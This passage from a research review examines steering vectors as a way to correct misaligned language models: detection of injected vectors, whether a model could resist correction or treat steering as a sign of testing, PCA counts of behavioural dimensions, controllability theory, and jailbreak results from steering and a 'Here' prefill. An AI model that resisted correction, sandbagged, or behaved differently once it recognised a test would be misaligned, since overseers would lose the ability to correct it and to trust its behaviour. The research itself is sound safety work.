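This does not mean that detection itself makes a model more compliant. Under strong steering, the original models often produced gibberish, which counted as a failure to steer them, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The fine-tuning also damaged the models. Without any steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of harmful requests before the training and 23% after. Gemma's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. A comparison with models given the same amount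 of unrelated fine-tuning would help separate this damage from the effect of detection.

Rivera and Africa's analysis of Gemma suggests why detecting an injected vector did not protect the model from its effects. The layers after the injection gradually turned different injected vectors towards one shared direction, which the model then used to report the injection. No mechanism used that signal to cancel the vector's effects. Rivera and Africa think that training a model to answer correctly despite injected vectors might teach it to cancel them, but they did not try it.

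A model that detects an intervention could cause problems even if it doesn't resist it. Developers steer models to suppress awareness of being tested, and a model that recognises the steering could take it as a sign of a test.

### What resistance to correction would look like

All of these experiments disturbed models that were not misaligned. When Llama dropped the body positions and went back to probability, it was doing what the user had asked, which is weak evidence about whether a misaligned model would go back to deceiving its user after a correction. Restarts may depend on a mismatch between question and answer, in which case most corrections would not trigger them. They may also depend on how the model usually behaves, in which case a misaligned model might return to its misaligned behavior.

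No published study seems to test this directly. McKenzie and colleagues list steering towards honesty or harmful content as an open question. Herbster and colleagues come closest, because they steered models towards honesty after a malicious system prompt or harmful fine-tuning had made them misbehave. But they set out to measure how much good behaviour steering could restore. A fifth of their fine-tuned Llama's answers stayed misaligned, which could simply be because the steering was too weak or the vector missed part of the fault.

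A better sign of resistance would be a correction that works at first and then fails while the vector is still active. Suppose steering cuts a model's rate of misaligned statements from 40% to 10% in the first part of a long answer, but the rate climbs back to 30% later on. Steering of any kind might fade in long answers, so experimenters would first have to rule this out, for instance by checking whether a vector for formal language keeps its effect in the same model. They could then look for latents that become active just before the misbehaviour returns. If these latents produce the resistance, setting them to zero should make the correction last longer, while zeroing random latents should not. Zeroing the suspected latents should also make little difference when no one is steering the model, since otherwise they may just be part of the original fault.

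Showing that a model deliberately resists correction would require evidence that detection plays a role. Models that detect steering miss some directions, so experimenters could look for pairs of corrective vectors that work equally well at first, but of which the model can detect only one. If the misbehaviour returned only under the detectable vector across many pairs, that would be good evidence that the model was responding to being corrected.

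## How many directions behaviour varies in

Checking whether a set of actuators covers most of the directions in which a model is likely to drift requires some idea of how many directions there are. A residual stream has thousands of dimensions, but a model's behaviour might vary along far fewer. Most attempts to count these directions compare a model's activations as it plays different characters or shows different traits.

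### Principal component analysis

The usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA). It takes a set of vectors, subtracts their average and finds the direction along which they differ most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and continues until no variation is left. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th of these directions, or components, the first k of them explain the share

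(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (sum of all λ)

Suppose four characters have the activations (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first component is the diagonal through the first two points, and the second is the other diagonal. The squared distances from the average add up to 36 along the first component and 4 along the second, so the first explains 90% of the variance.

If a few components explain 70% of the variance, recording only each vector's position along them loses 30% of the squared differences. In the example, keeping only the first component loses just 10%, but it makes the last two characters identical.

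### Characters and traits

Lu and colleagues, who introduced activation capping, applied PCA to the average activations of their 275 roles at the middle layer of three open models. Each role could supply up to two vectors, one from answers in which the model fully became the character and one from answers in which it still called itself an AI. This gave 377 to 463 vectors per model. Explaining 70% of their variance took 4 components in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. It would have taken roughly 260 to 320 if the vectors had been equally long and at right angles to one another, so the characters share a lot of structure.

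The first component was almost the same in all three models. It ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers, consultants and the default assistant, and the roles' positions along it correlated above 0.92 for every pair of models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component separated collective beings such as swarms from individuals such as teenagers, but in Gemma it separated informal roles from systematic ones. Gemma's third component had almost nothing in common with those of the other two models. A developer could therefore expect to find something like the first direction in a new model, but would have to measure the others in that model.

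These components describe differences between characters, which are only part of what activations contain. In 18,777 responses from ordinary chat conversations, the components of persona space explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues think most of the rest concerns the content and syntax of the response. Content can still matter for safety, since a model could write a program with a security hole without changing character.

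The count also depends on which vectors are analysed. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, such as "calm" or "flippant", Gemma and Qwen needed 4 components to explain 70% of the variance, and Llama needed 7, down from 19 for the roles. They built each trait vector by subtracting answers that avoided the trait from answers that showed it, which may have removed some of the variation found among the roles.

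A larger set of traits gave a similar result in one smaller model. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, took 385 scales from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters, for example from "cold" to "warm". For each scale, they had Qwen 2.5 7B respond to everyday situations from each end, then subtracted the average activations to get a direction. The first two components of these directions explained 37% and 22% of the variance, and the third explained less than 10%. It took 21 components to explain 90%.

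Geng and colleagues also calculated the participation ratio, which needs no cut-off:

(sum of all λ)² / (sum of all λ²)

If the variance is spread equally over n directions, the ratio is n. The four-character example gives 1.2, because one direction holds most of the variance, and the 385 traits give 5.16. One can therefore count two, five or 21 dimensions in the same data, depending on how much of the remaining variance one ignores.

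The two main components correspond roughly to intellectual competence and social warmth, which psychologists have long found in people's impressions of one another. The relations among the model's traits had a correlation of 0.77 with those in the volunteers' ratings. The model has apparently learned how people think personality traits go together, but it is less clear that its own faults would follow the same pattern.

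### Behaviours with several directions

A single behaviour can involve several directions, even though counts for the whole space of characters are low. Refusal was the best-known example of a behaviour thought to have only one, after a 2024 study by Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controlled it. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method for finding cones in which every direction affects refusal. A cone is the set of all mixtures of several basis directions with no negative weights. The method found cones of up to five dimensions in every model studied, across the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

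Malik and ElSherief found 22 directions for refusal with iterative nullspace projection. The number of directions that mattered varied with the kind of request, so refusal may consist of several partly separate tendencies. Emoji use came closer to depending on a single direction. They got an average of 9.5 emojis using only the first direction and 13.5 using the full set.

The figures of 5 and 22 for refusal are compatible because the methods count different things. A direction belongs to a cone only if it affects refusal by itself. Nullspace projection continues as long as a classifier can detect the concept, and some of what it detects may be traces that the model never uses.

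One named behaviour may take up five dimensions, but separately named traits can also overlap. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper about which parts of a language model could count as a mind, discusses the seven persona vectors that Runjin Chen and colleagues found, including evil, sycophancy and humour. Such vectors are not independent, and fine-tuning can shift several of them together, so the seven traits may span fewer than seven dimensions.

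### Counting in weight space

An older line of research asked how many numbers must change for a model to learn something new. In 2020, Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned language models while restricting the weights to

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the original weights, z is a short list of adjustable numbers and P is a fixed random matrix that spreads them over all the weights. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest length of z that achieves 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. For RoBERTa, a model with hundreds of millions of weights, about 200 numbers were enough to learn to recognise paraphrases. The finding helped to inspire LoRA.

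Intrinsic dimension reflects how many conditions a particular task places on a model's weights, and another task would place different ones. A value of a few hundred therefore doesn't show that the model's behaviour has only a few hundred dimensions. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights and a task requires only that they add up to 5. Moving the weights along almost any single random direction can bring the sum to 5, so the intrinsic dimension is 1, although the weights can still vary in 1,000 directions. The result is encouraging for repairing one well-specified fault, which may need only a small change, but it provides little evidence about how many different faults a model could develop.

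A change to a model can also span a different number of dimensions in weight space than in activation space. Beckmann and Butlin note that a simple LoRA adapter can learn to add a constant vector to the residual stream, which is the same as steering. In that case, training changes many weights but moves the activations along one direction, and the model may behave differently in almost every conversation. Another small change to the weights could move activations in many directions, but only on a few inputs.

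### Dimensions depend on the list

PCA can only find variation that the examples contain, and it gives more weight to whatever they contain most of. If the list in the four-character example had ten copies of the first pair, the first component would explain 99% of the variance instead of 90%, even though the model was the same. Real lists don't repeat entries exactly, but a list with many wizards and ghosts will make the difference between ghosts and consultants look larger than a list of office workers would.

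Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to help develop their list of roles, and they suspect that the list misses some dimensions. They take the small number of components as a sign that they have at least captured the important dimensions. That inference seems too strong, since a list that left out a whole kind of behaviour could also produce few components. The characters and traits are also mostly human. A model that deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities, or that exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, might do so in the voice of an ordinary assistant.

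A model may also refuse to show the behaviour an experimenter wants to measure. When Geng and colleagues told Qwen to show a trait, they got too few usable examples of the harmful end for 18 of 54 morally loaded scales. The problem disappeared when they asked for a named fictional character known for the trait. An experimenter who used only the plain instruction would have dropped those scales and missed some of the variation most relevant to safety.

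Even a character that a model plays without refusing may differ from the same character produced by training. Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments in which models played historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of what is true stayed largely the same. Emergent misalignment changed those representations more broadly. If role-play is often this shallow, PCA on role vectors may mainly describe how a model plays roles, and could miss dimensions that matter when its dispositions change.

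### Variance is not importance

The components with the most variance may not be the ones that should worry a developer. If a dangerous behaviour occurs in one answer out of 1,000 and moves the activations by 5 along its own direction, it adds about 0.025 to the total variance (25 × 0.001). An ordinary difference in tone with a variance of 4 adds 160 times as much, so the dangerous direction would rank far down the list of components, among those an analyst discards as noise. Rare behaviour is even harder to detect in role vectors, because each one averages as many as 1,200 answers.

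The largest component can also miss common behaviour. In the study by Lu and colleagues, the main axis barely separates the angel from the more harmful demon. Smaller components can carry a good deal of information. When Geng and colleagues removed the first component from all 385 trait directions, the correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.76 to 0.61.

A developer could correct for this by choosing directions according to the harm they can do, for instance by pushing the model along each one and testing it. This takes much more work than PCA and requires tests for those harms. Nadaf's four persona directions come closer to this approach, since adding them to a healthy model made it misaligned.

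### Directions in activations and directions in behaviour

Some variation in activations may have no effect on what a model does. If one coordinate has a variance of 99 and another a variance of 1, and only the second affects the output, PCA will attribute 99% of the variance to a direction that has no effect on the output. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the model uses the structure they found. Lu and colleagues tested their main axis by steering, but interpreted the later components only from which roles lay at each end.

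Even a direction that affects behaviour may do so in different ways, depending on the model and the strength of the steering. When Lu and colleagues steered models away from the assistant, Qwen tended to invent a human life for itself. Once, while playing an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Gemma tended to adopt non-human identities, and Llama adopted both kinds about equally often. Under stronger steering, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, poetic prose.

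The meaning of a direction can also depend on the state of the rest of the model. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study that found a direction for how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, this direction was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but under an evil persona it was strongly active for phishing. Strengthening it would presumably have different effects in the two cases. In their own experiment on one conversation, Beckmann and Butlin capped Qwen's activations only while it was writing. The capping hardly changed the readings along the main axis taken while Qwen processed the user's messages, which they take to suggest that the axis describes the user at those points.

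Researchers could get closer to answering Millidge's question by measuring behaviour. They could score many models that had drifted in different ways on many kinds of misconduct, then apply PCA to the scores, giving more weight to the more harmful kinds. Domingues and colleagues collected roughly this kind of data when they scored eight open models on eight bad behaviours. But the differences among eight models can span at most seven dimensions, so researchers would need many more models to find out whether the true number of dimensions is small.

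## Which of those directions the interventions reach

The formal test for controllability applies to linear systems, in which the next state x′ depends on the current state x and the operator's push u:

x′ = Ax + Bu

The vector x lists n quantities, such as the severity of n faults. The matrix A describes how the system changes by itself from one round to the next, and B describes what a push changes directly. After two rounds the state is A²x + ABu₀ + Bu₁, where u₀ and u₁ are the two pushes. By then u₀ has gone through A, so it may have affected quantities that it did not touch directly. After n rounds, the pushes can add any combination of the columns of

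[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

The system is controllable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its columns are linearly independent. Rounds after the nth add no new directions.

### Two faults and one actuator

Suppose a model has two faults, sycophancy (x₁) and overconfidence (x₂), and the target for both is zero. The only intervention acts on sycophancy, so B = (1, 0). If A is the identity matrix, each fault stays the same unless an intervention changes it. AB then equals B, the test matrix has rank 1, and no sequence of interventions can change the overconfidence.

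Now suppose that half of any sycophancy carries over into overconfidence in the next round:

A = [[1, 0], [0.5, 1]]

This makes AB equal to (1, 0.5), which is linearly independent of B, so the rank is 2 and the system is controllable. If the model starts at (0, 1), overconfident but not sycophantic, a push of −2 moves it to (−2, 1), where it contradicts its users for no reason. In the next round, the coupling lowers overconfidence by 1 and a push of +2 cancels the contrariness, which brings the model to (0, 0).

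The operator can reach more states than they can hold. Each round, overconfidence changes by half the value of sycophancy, so the operator can hold overconfidence at any level, but only by keeping sycophancy at zero. If continued training also added 0.1 to overconfidence each round, the operator would have to keep sycophancy at −0.2 permanently to hold overconfidence steady. Holding both faults at freely chosen values requires a second actuator.

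The rank also doesn't measure how large a push a correction needs. With a coupling of 0.01 instead of 0.5, the rank is still 2, but the same correction would need a first push of −100, and a real model would probably produce gibberish at a much smaller push. The test assumes that the operator can push equally well in both directions, but several of the steering vectors described earlier worked much better in one direction than in the other.

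### How far the linear picture fits a network

We can apply this to a language model by treating its layers as the successive rounds, as Skifstad and colleagues do for their optimal controller. Their equations allow a push in every direction at every layer, which makes B the identity, so the model passes the rank test even without coupling. This holds for small changes around an average path through the layers. But for a single behaviour, the controller they run pushes along only one fixed direction per layer. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, such pushes could shift the final activation along at most 32 independent directions. The planning also covers one token at a time and leaves out how each generated token affects the next.

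When a developer repeatedly tests and corrects a model, each cycle is one round, and x describes the model's behaviour. If the weights are frozen and nothing makes the model drift, A is the identity. Coupling between layers belongs in B, because it has already had its effect by the time the behaviour appears. The column of B for a steering vector therefore includes all the vector's effects on behaviour, including side effects. Because A is the identity, the effects of the interventions must span the space by themselves, so correcting n faults independently takes at least n interventions with independent effects.

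Side effects don't necessarily reduce the range of changes these interventions can make. If one vector changes two faults by (1, −0.3) and another changes them by (0.2, 1), the operator can produce any combination of changes to the two faults by adjusting the vectors' strengths, as long as their effects add up when both are active. When a model keeps learning, one round can affect the next, as emergent misalignment shows. But no published study seems to have measured these effects well enough for a developer to use them to plan a correction.

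A developer also needs to control only the behaviours that matter, not every activation, which makes the test less demanding. If y = Cx lists those behaviours, C times the matrix above needs a rank equal to the number of behaviours. Passing this test can be misleading if y lists too few behaviours. Suppose y contains only the sum of the two faults. A push of −1 moves the model from (0, 1) to (−1, 1), which brings the sum to zero but leaves the model as overconfident as before. A single overall misalignment score has the same weakness.

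### Measuring reach by sampling

A proof that a model is controllable may mean little in practice. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Soatto's group that language models can reach any meaning under idealised assumptions, but the probability of reaching some of those meanings may be negligible.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, measure reach directly and without assuming that the model is linear. They start from one conversation, try many randomly chosen inputs and record which output values appear. They repeat this from other starting conversations and keep the values that nearly all of them can reach. If the output has N distinguishable levels, the number of samples m needed from each start is

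m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

where p is the lowest probability that counts as reachable and δ is the accepted risk of missing a level. For 10 levels, with p and δ both at 0.05, this gives 104 samples.

The method works for any kind of intervention, though the experiments used prompts. In one, the researchers asked three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters for stories at a given level of formality and told them after each attempt how far off they were. Without examples in the prompt, none could reach every level within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B could not. Those two often overshot the target despite the feedback. Larger Qwen models reached more levels, but even the 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random answers would miss by 0.33.

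Control also varied with the task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers and strings of a given length, but poor at matching a given level of formality. Cheng and colleagues stress that their guarantees hold only for the chosen inputs, starting conversations and measurement. Testing several behaviours together soon requires many samples. The formula requires at least one per combination, and five behaviours with ten levels each have 100,000 combinations. Fewer samples would be enough if behaviour varies along as few dimensions as the counts in the previous section suggest.

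### What steering can induce

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) is the broadest survey of behaviours for steering. Bas and Novak built vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, each from five prompts that called for the behaviour and five that called for its opposite or for neutral answers. They added the vectors at layer 15, and GPT-4.1 graded from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers showed the behaviour. The table compares the average grades with those the same model received when it was simply told what to be.

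| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment traits, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Formatting habits gave mixed results. Steering produced double spacing reliably but often did worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

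Bas and Novak conclude that steering changes dispositions but cannot supply knowledge. They argue that a vector can make the model sound different without calling up the facts of Marie Curie's life. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of knowledge from that of complexity. A public figure combines a manner of speaking, a profession and a biography, and one direction might fail to convey that combination even if each part were easy to steer.

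The steered text was much less coherent than the prompted text, averaging 49.3 against about 88, and much less relevant to the question, averaging 44.0 against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models (one of them a GPT model). These averages cover all trials, apparently including strengths that were far too high, so they probably exaggerate the damage at a well-chosen strength. Most behaviours became stronger as the steering strength rose to a moderate level, then weakened as it rose further. Millidge's modest requirement therefore held over only part of the range.

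The main limitation for correcting a model is that Bas and Novak induced traits and did not suppress them. Their vectors raised hallucination by more than 60 points over prompting, but this does not show that a developer could use steering to lower it. In Raj's free-text tests, steering in either direction increased hallucination. On this evidence, the good results for misalignment traits are more useful to an attacker than to a developer.

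### Reach shrinks as the target becomes more specific

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets targets at three levels of detail. One general target is to express autonomy. A narrower version is to do so by describing choices the model makes for itself, and the narrowest requires the word "self-authored". A judge model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 4, for how well it expressed the target, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is low if any one of them is low. The next table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over targets for language, personality and sentiment.

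| Method | General aim | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Steering with a difference of averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Steering with a trained vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |

Steering works as well as prompting for the general aim and somewhat worse for manner, and with ordinary vectors it almost never produces the exact wording. The vectors trained with the method from Wu's group do better but still fall well short of a prompt. The same decline appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. This may help explain why steering did poorly in AxBench, since that benchmark takes its concepts from sparse autoencoder latents, which are often very specific.

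Few safety problems depend on one particular word, but many rules for AI agents are specific. A rule such as "Ask before deleting a file" is closer to the narrow targets than the general ones. A vector might make an agent more cautious overall without making it follow that rule. Xu and colleagues did not test this, since their benchmark leaves out tool use, long conversations and safety-critical subjects. They also steered towards only one target at a time, so it is unknown whether the effects of several vectors add up as the linear model assumes.

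Both studies steered at a single layer, so some behaviours that seemed out of reach might have responded to steering at another layer. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) argues that a useful single direction usually exists and that the hard part is finding the right layer and strength. But it also reports that for some concepts the averaged vector is a poor compromise between different directions, which lengthens the search and limits the best possible result. A better search would therefore probably bring some of these behaviours within reach, but not all of them.

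### Steering reaches states that no prompt produces

Steering is worse than prompting at many specific targets, but it can put a network into internal states that prompting cannot. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that a steered activation is almost surely one that no prompt would produce in the unsteered model.

Prompts consist of whole tokens, so they can be listed, and their activations are only scattered points in a continuous space. A random steering vector would almost never move an activation exactly onto one of these points, just as adding a random decimal to a whole number almost never gives another whole number. Real steering vectors aren't random, because they come from the model's own activations. Mishra and colleagues therefore treat the distance between a steered activation and a prompt's activation as a function of the model's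 weights. This function is smooth enough that, unless it is zero for all weights, the weights that make it zero have probability zero. They construct weights for which it isn't zero, which rules out an exact match in practice. They also show that even if a vector is designed to force a match at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next.

The theorem excludes only exact matches. An activation that differed from a prompt's activation by a billionth would satisfy the theorem, but the difference would hardly change what the model wrote. The experiments suggest that the distances are much larger, at least in three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. An algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations worked on ordinary activations but failed on steered ones at the first token. When Mishra and colleagues instead took the closest token at each position, they usually recovered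 the original prompt. Without steering, that prompt produced the model's normal answer, such as a refusal.

Different internal states can still lead to similar behaviour. With 32 or 64 examples of harmful answers in its prompt, a model stopped refusing, much as it did under steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. Llama 3 8B also gave harmful answers 92.8% of the time when its reply was made to begin with "Here", compared with 99.0% under steering and 3.8% with neither. In a version of the model trained to withstand disturbances to its activations, the "Here" attack never worked, while steering succeeded 91.0% of the time. Steering can therefore also change behaviour in cases where this one attack can't.

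Steering can put a model into states that no prompt produces. Ordinary safety tests vary only the prompt, so they miss these states when run on the unsteered model, and good results don't carry over to the steered one. A developer who steers a model to correct it therefore has to repeat the tests with the vector active. Retraining avoids this particular problem because prompts produce every state that the retrained model reaches on ordinary inputs, so tests can at least in principle find any of them.

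### Where the gaps are

Behaviour that appears only under rare conditions is hard to reach with any of these methods. A steering vector that is always on has the advantage of also acting when the rare condition occurs. But developers usually build and test the vector on ordinary examples, and Tan and colleagues found that vectors transfer less well to situations where the unsteered model behaves differently than it does on those examples. Checking the result also takes many samples. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 samples and outputs are graded only as safe or unsafe, the formula from Cheng and colleagues requires about 37,000 samples from each starting conversation, again with δ at 0.05.

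Goals and plans are another gap. Most of the behaviours in these studies are traits that appear in a single answer, such as warmth or flattery. A goal can lead to opposite actions in different situations, and a plan unfolds over many steps, so adding the same vector everywhere suits neither well. The closest evidence is on patterns of reasoning, which, like goals, govern how a model reaches its answer. Xu and colleagues built a separate set of targets for these patterns, such as drawing conclusions only from stated premises. Even for the general aims in this set, the best steering method scored 2.69 in Gemma, 2.19 in Qwen and 2.19 in Llama, while a prompt without examples scored 3.08, 3.26 and 3.43.

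Feedback can also fail in directions that nothing measures. Suppose the interventions can change sycophancy and deception, and the measurements cover deception and power seeking. A feedback loop can then correct only deception, unless the faults are coupled. The operator cannot tell how much to change sycophancy and has no way to change power seeking.

One view is that further training closes all these gaps, because it can change every weight. In the linear model, B is then the identity again, this time in weight space, so the rank test is trivially satisfied. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers provide some support for this view, since they used training to reduce deception and power seeking as well as simpler faults.

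The opposing view is that being able to change a direction is no use without a signal to change it. In the earlier two-input example, training could have changed the trigger's weight but didn't, because the trigger never appeared in the data.

Each view fits a different kind of fault. The first view is closer to the truth for faults that developers know about and can reproduce, because they can write examples and train on them. For unknown faults, they have to rely on the effects of training spreading beyond its examples, as when OpenAI's training against covert actions reduced them in unfamiliar tests. But training can also have harmful side effects, and developers couldn't tell which had happened without measuring. A developer who can already retrain the whole model would therefore usually extend the loop's coverage more by adding a sensor than by adding another actuator.
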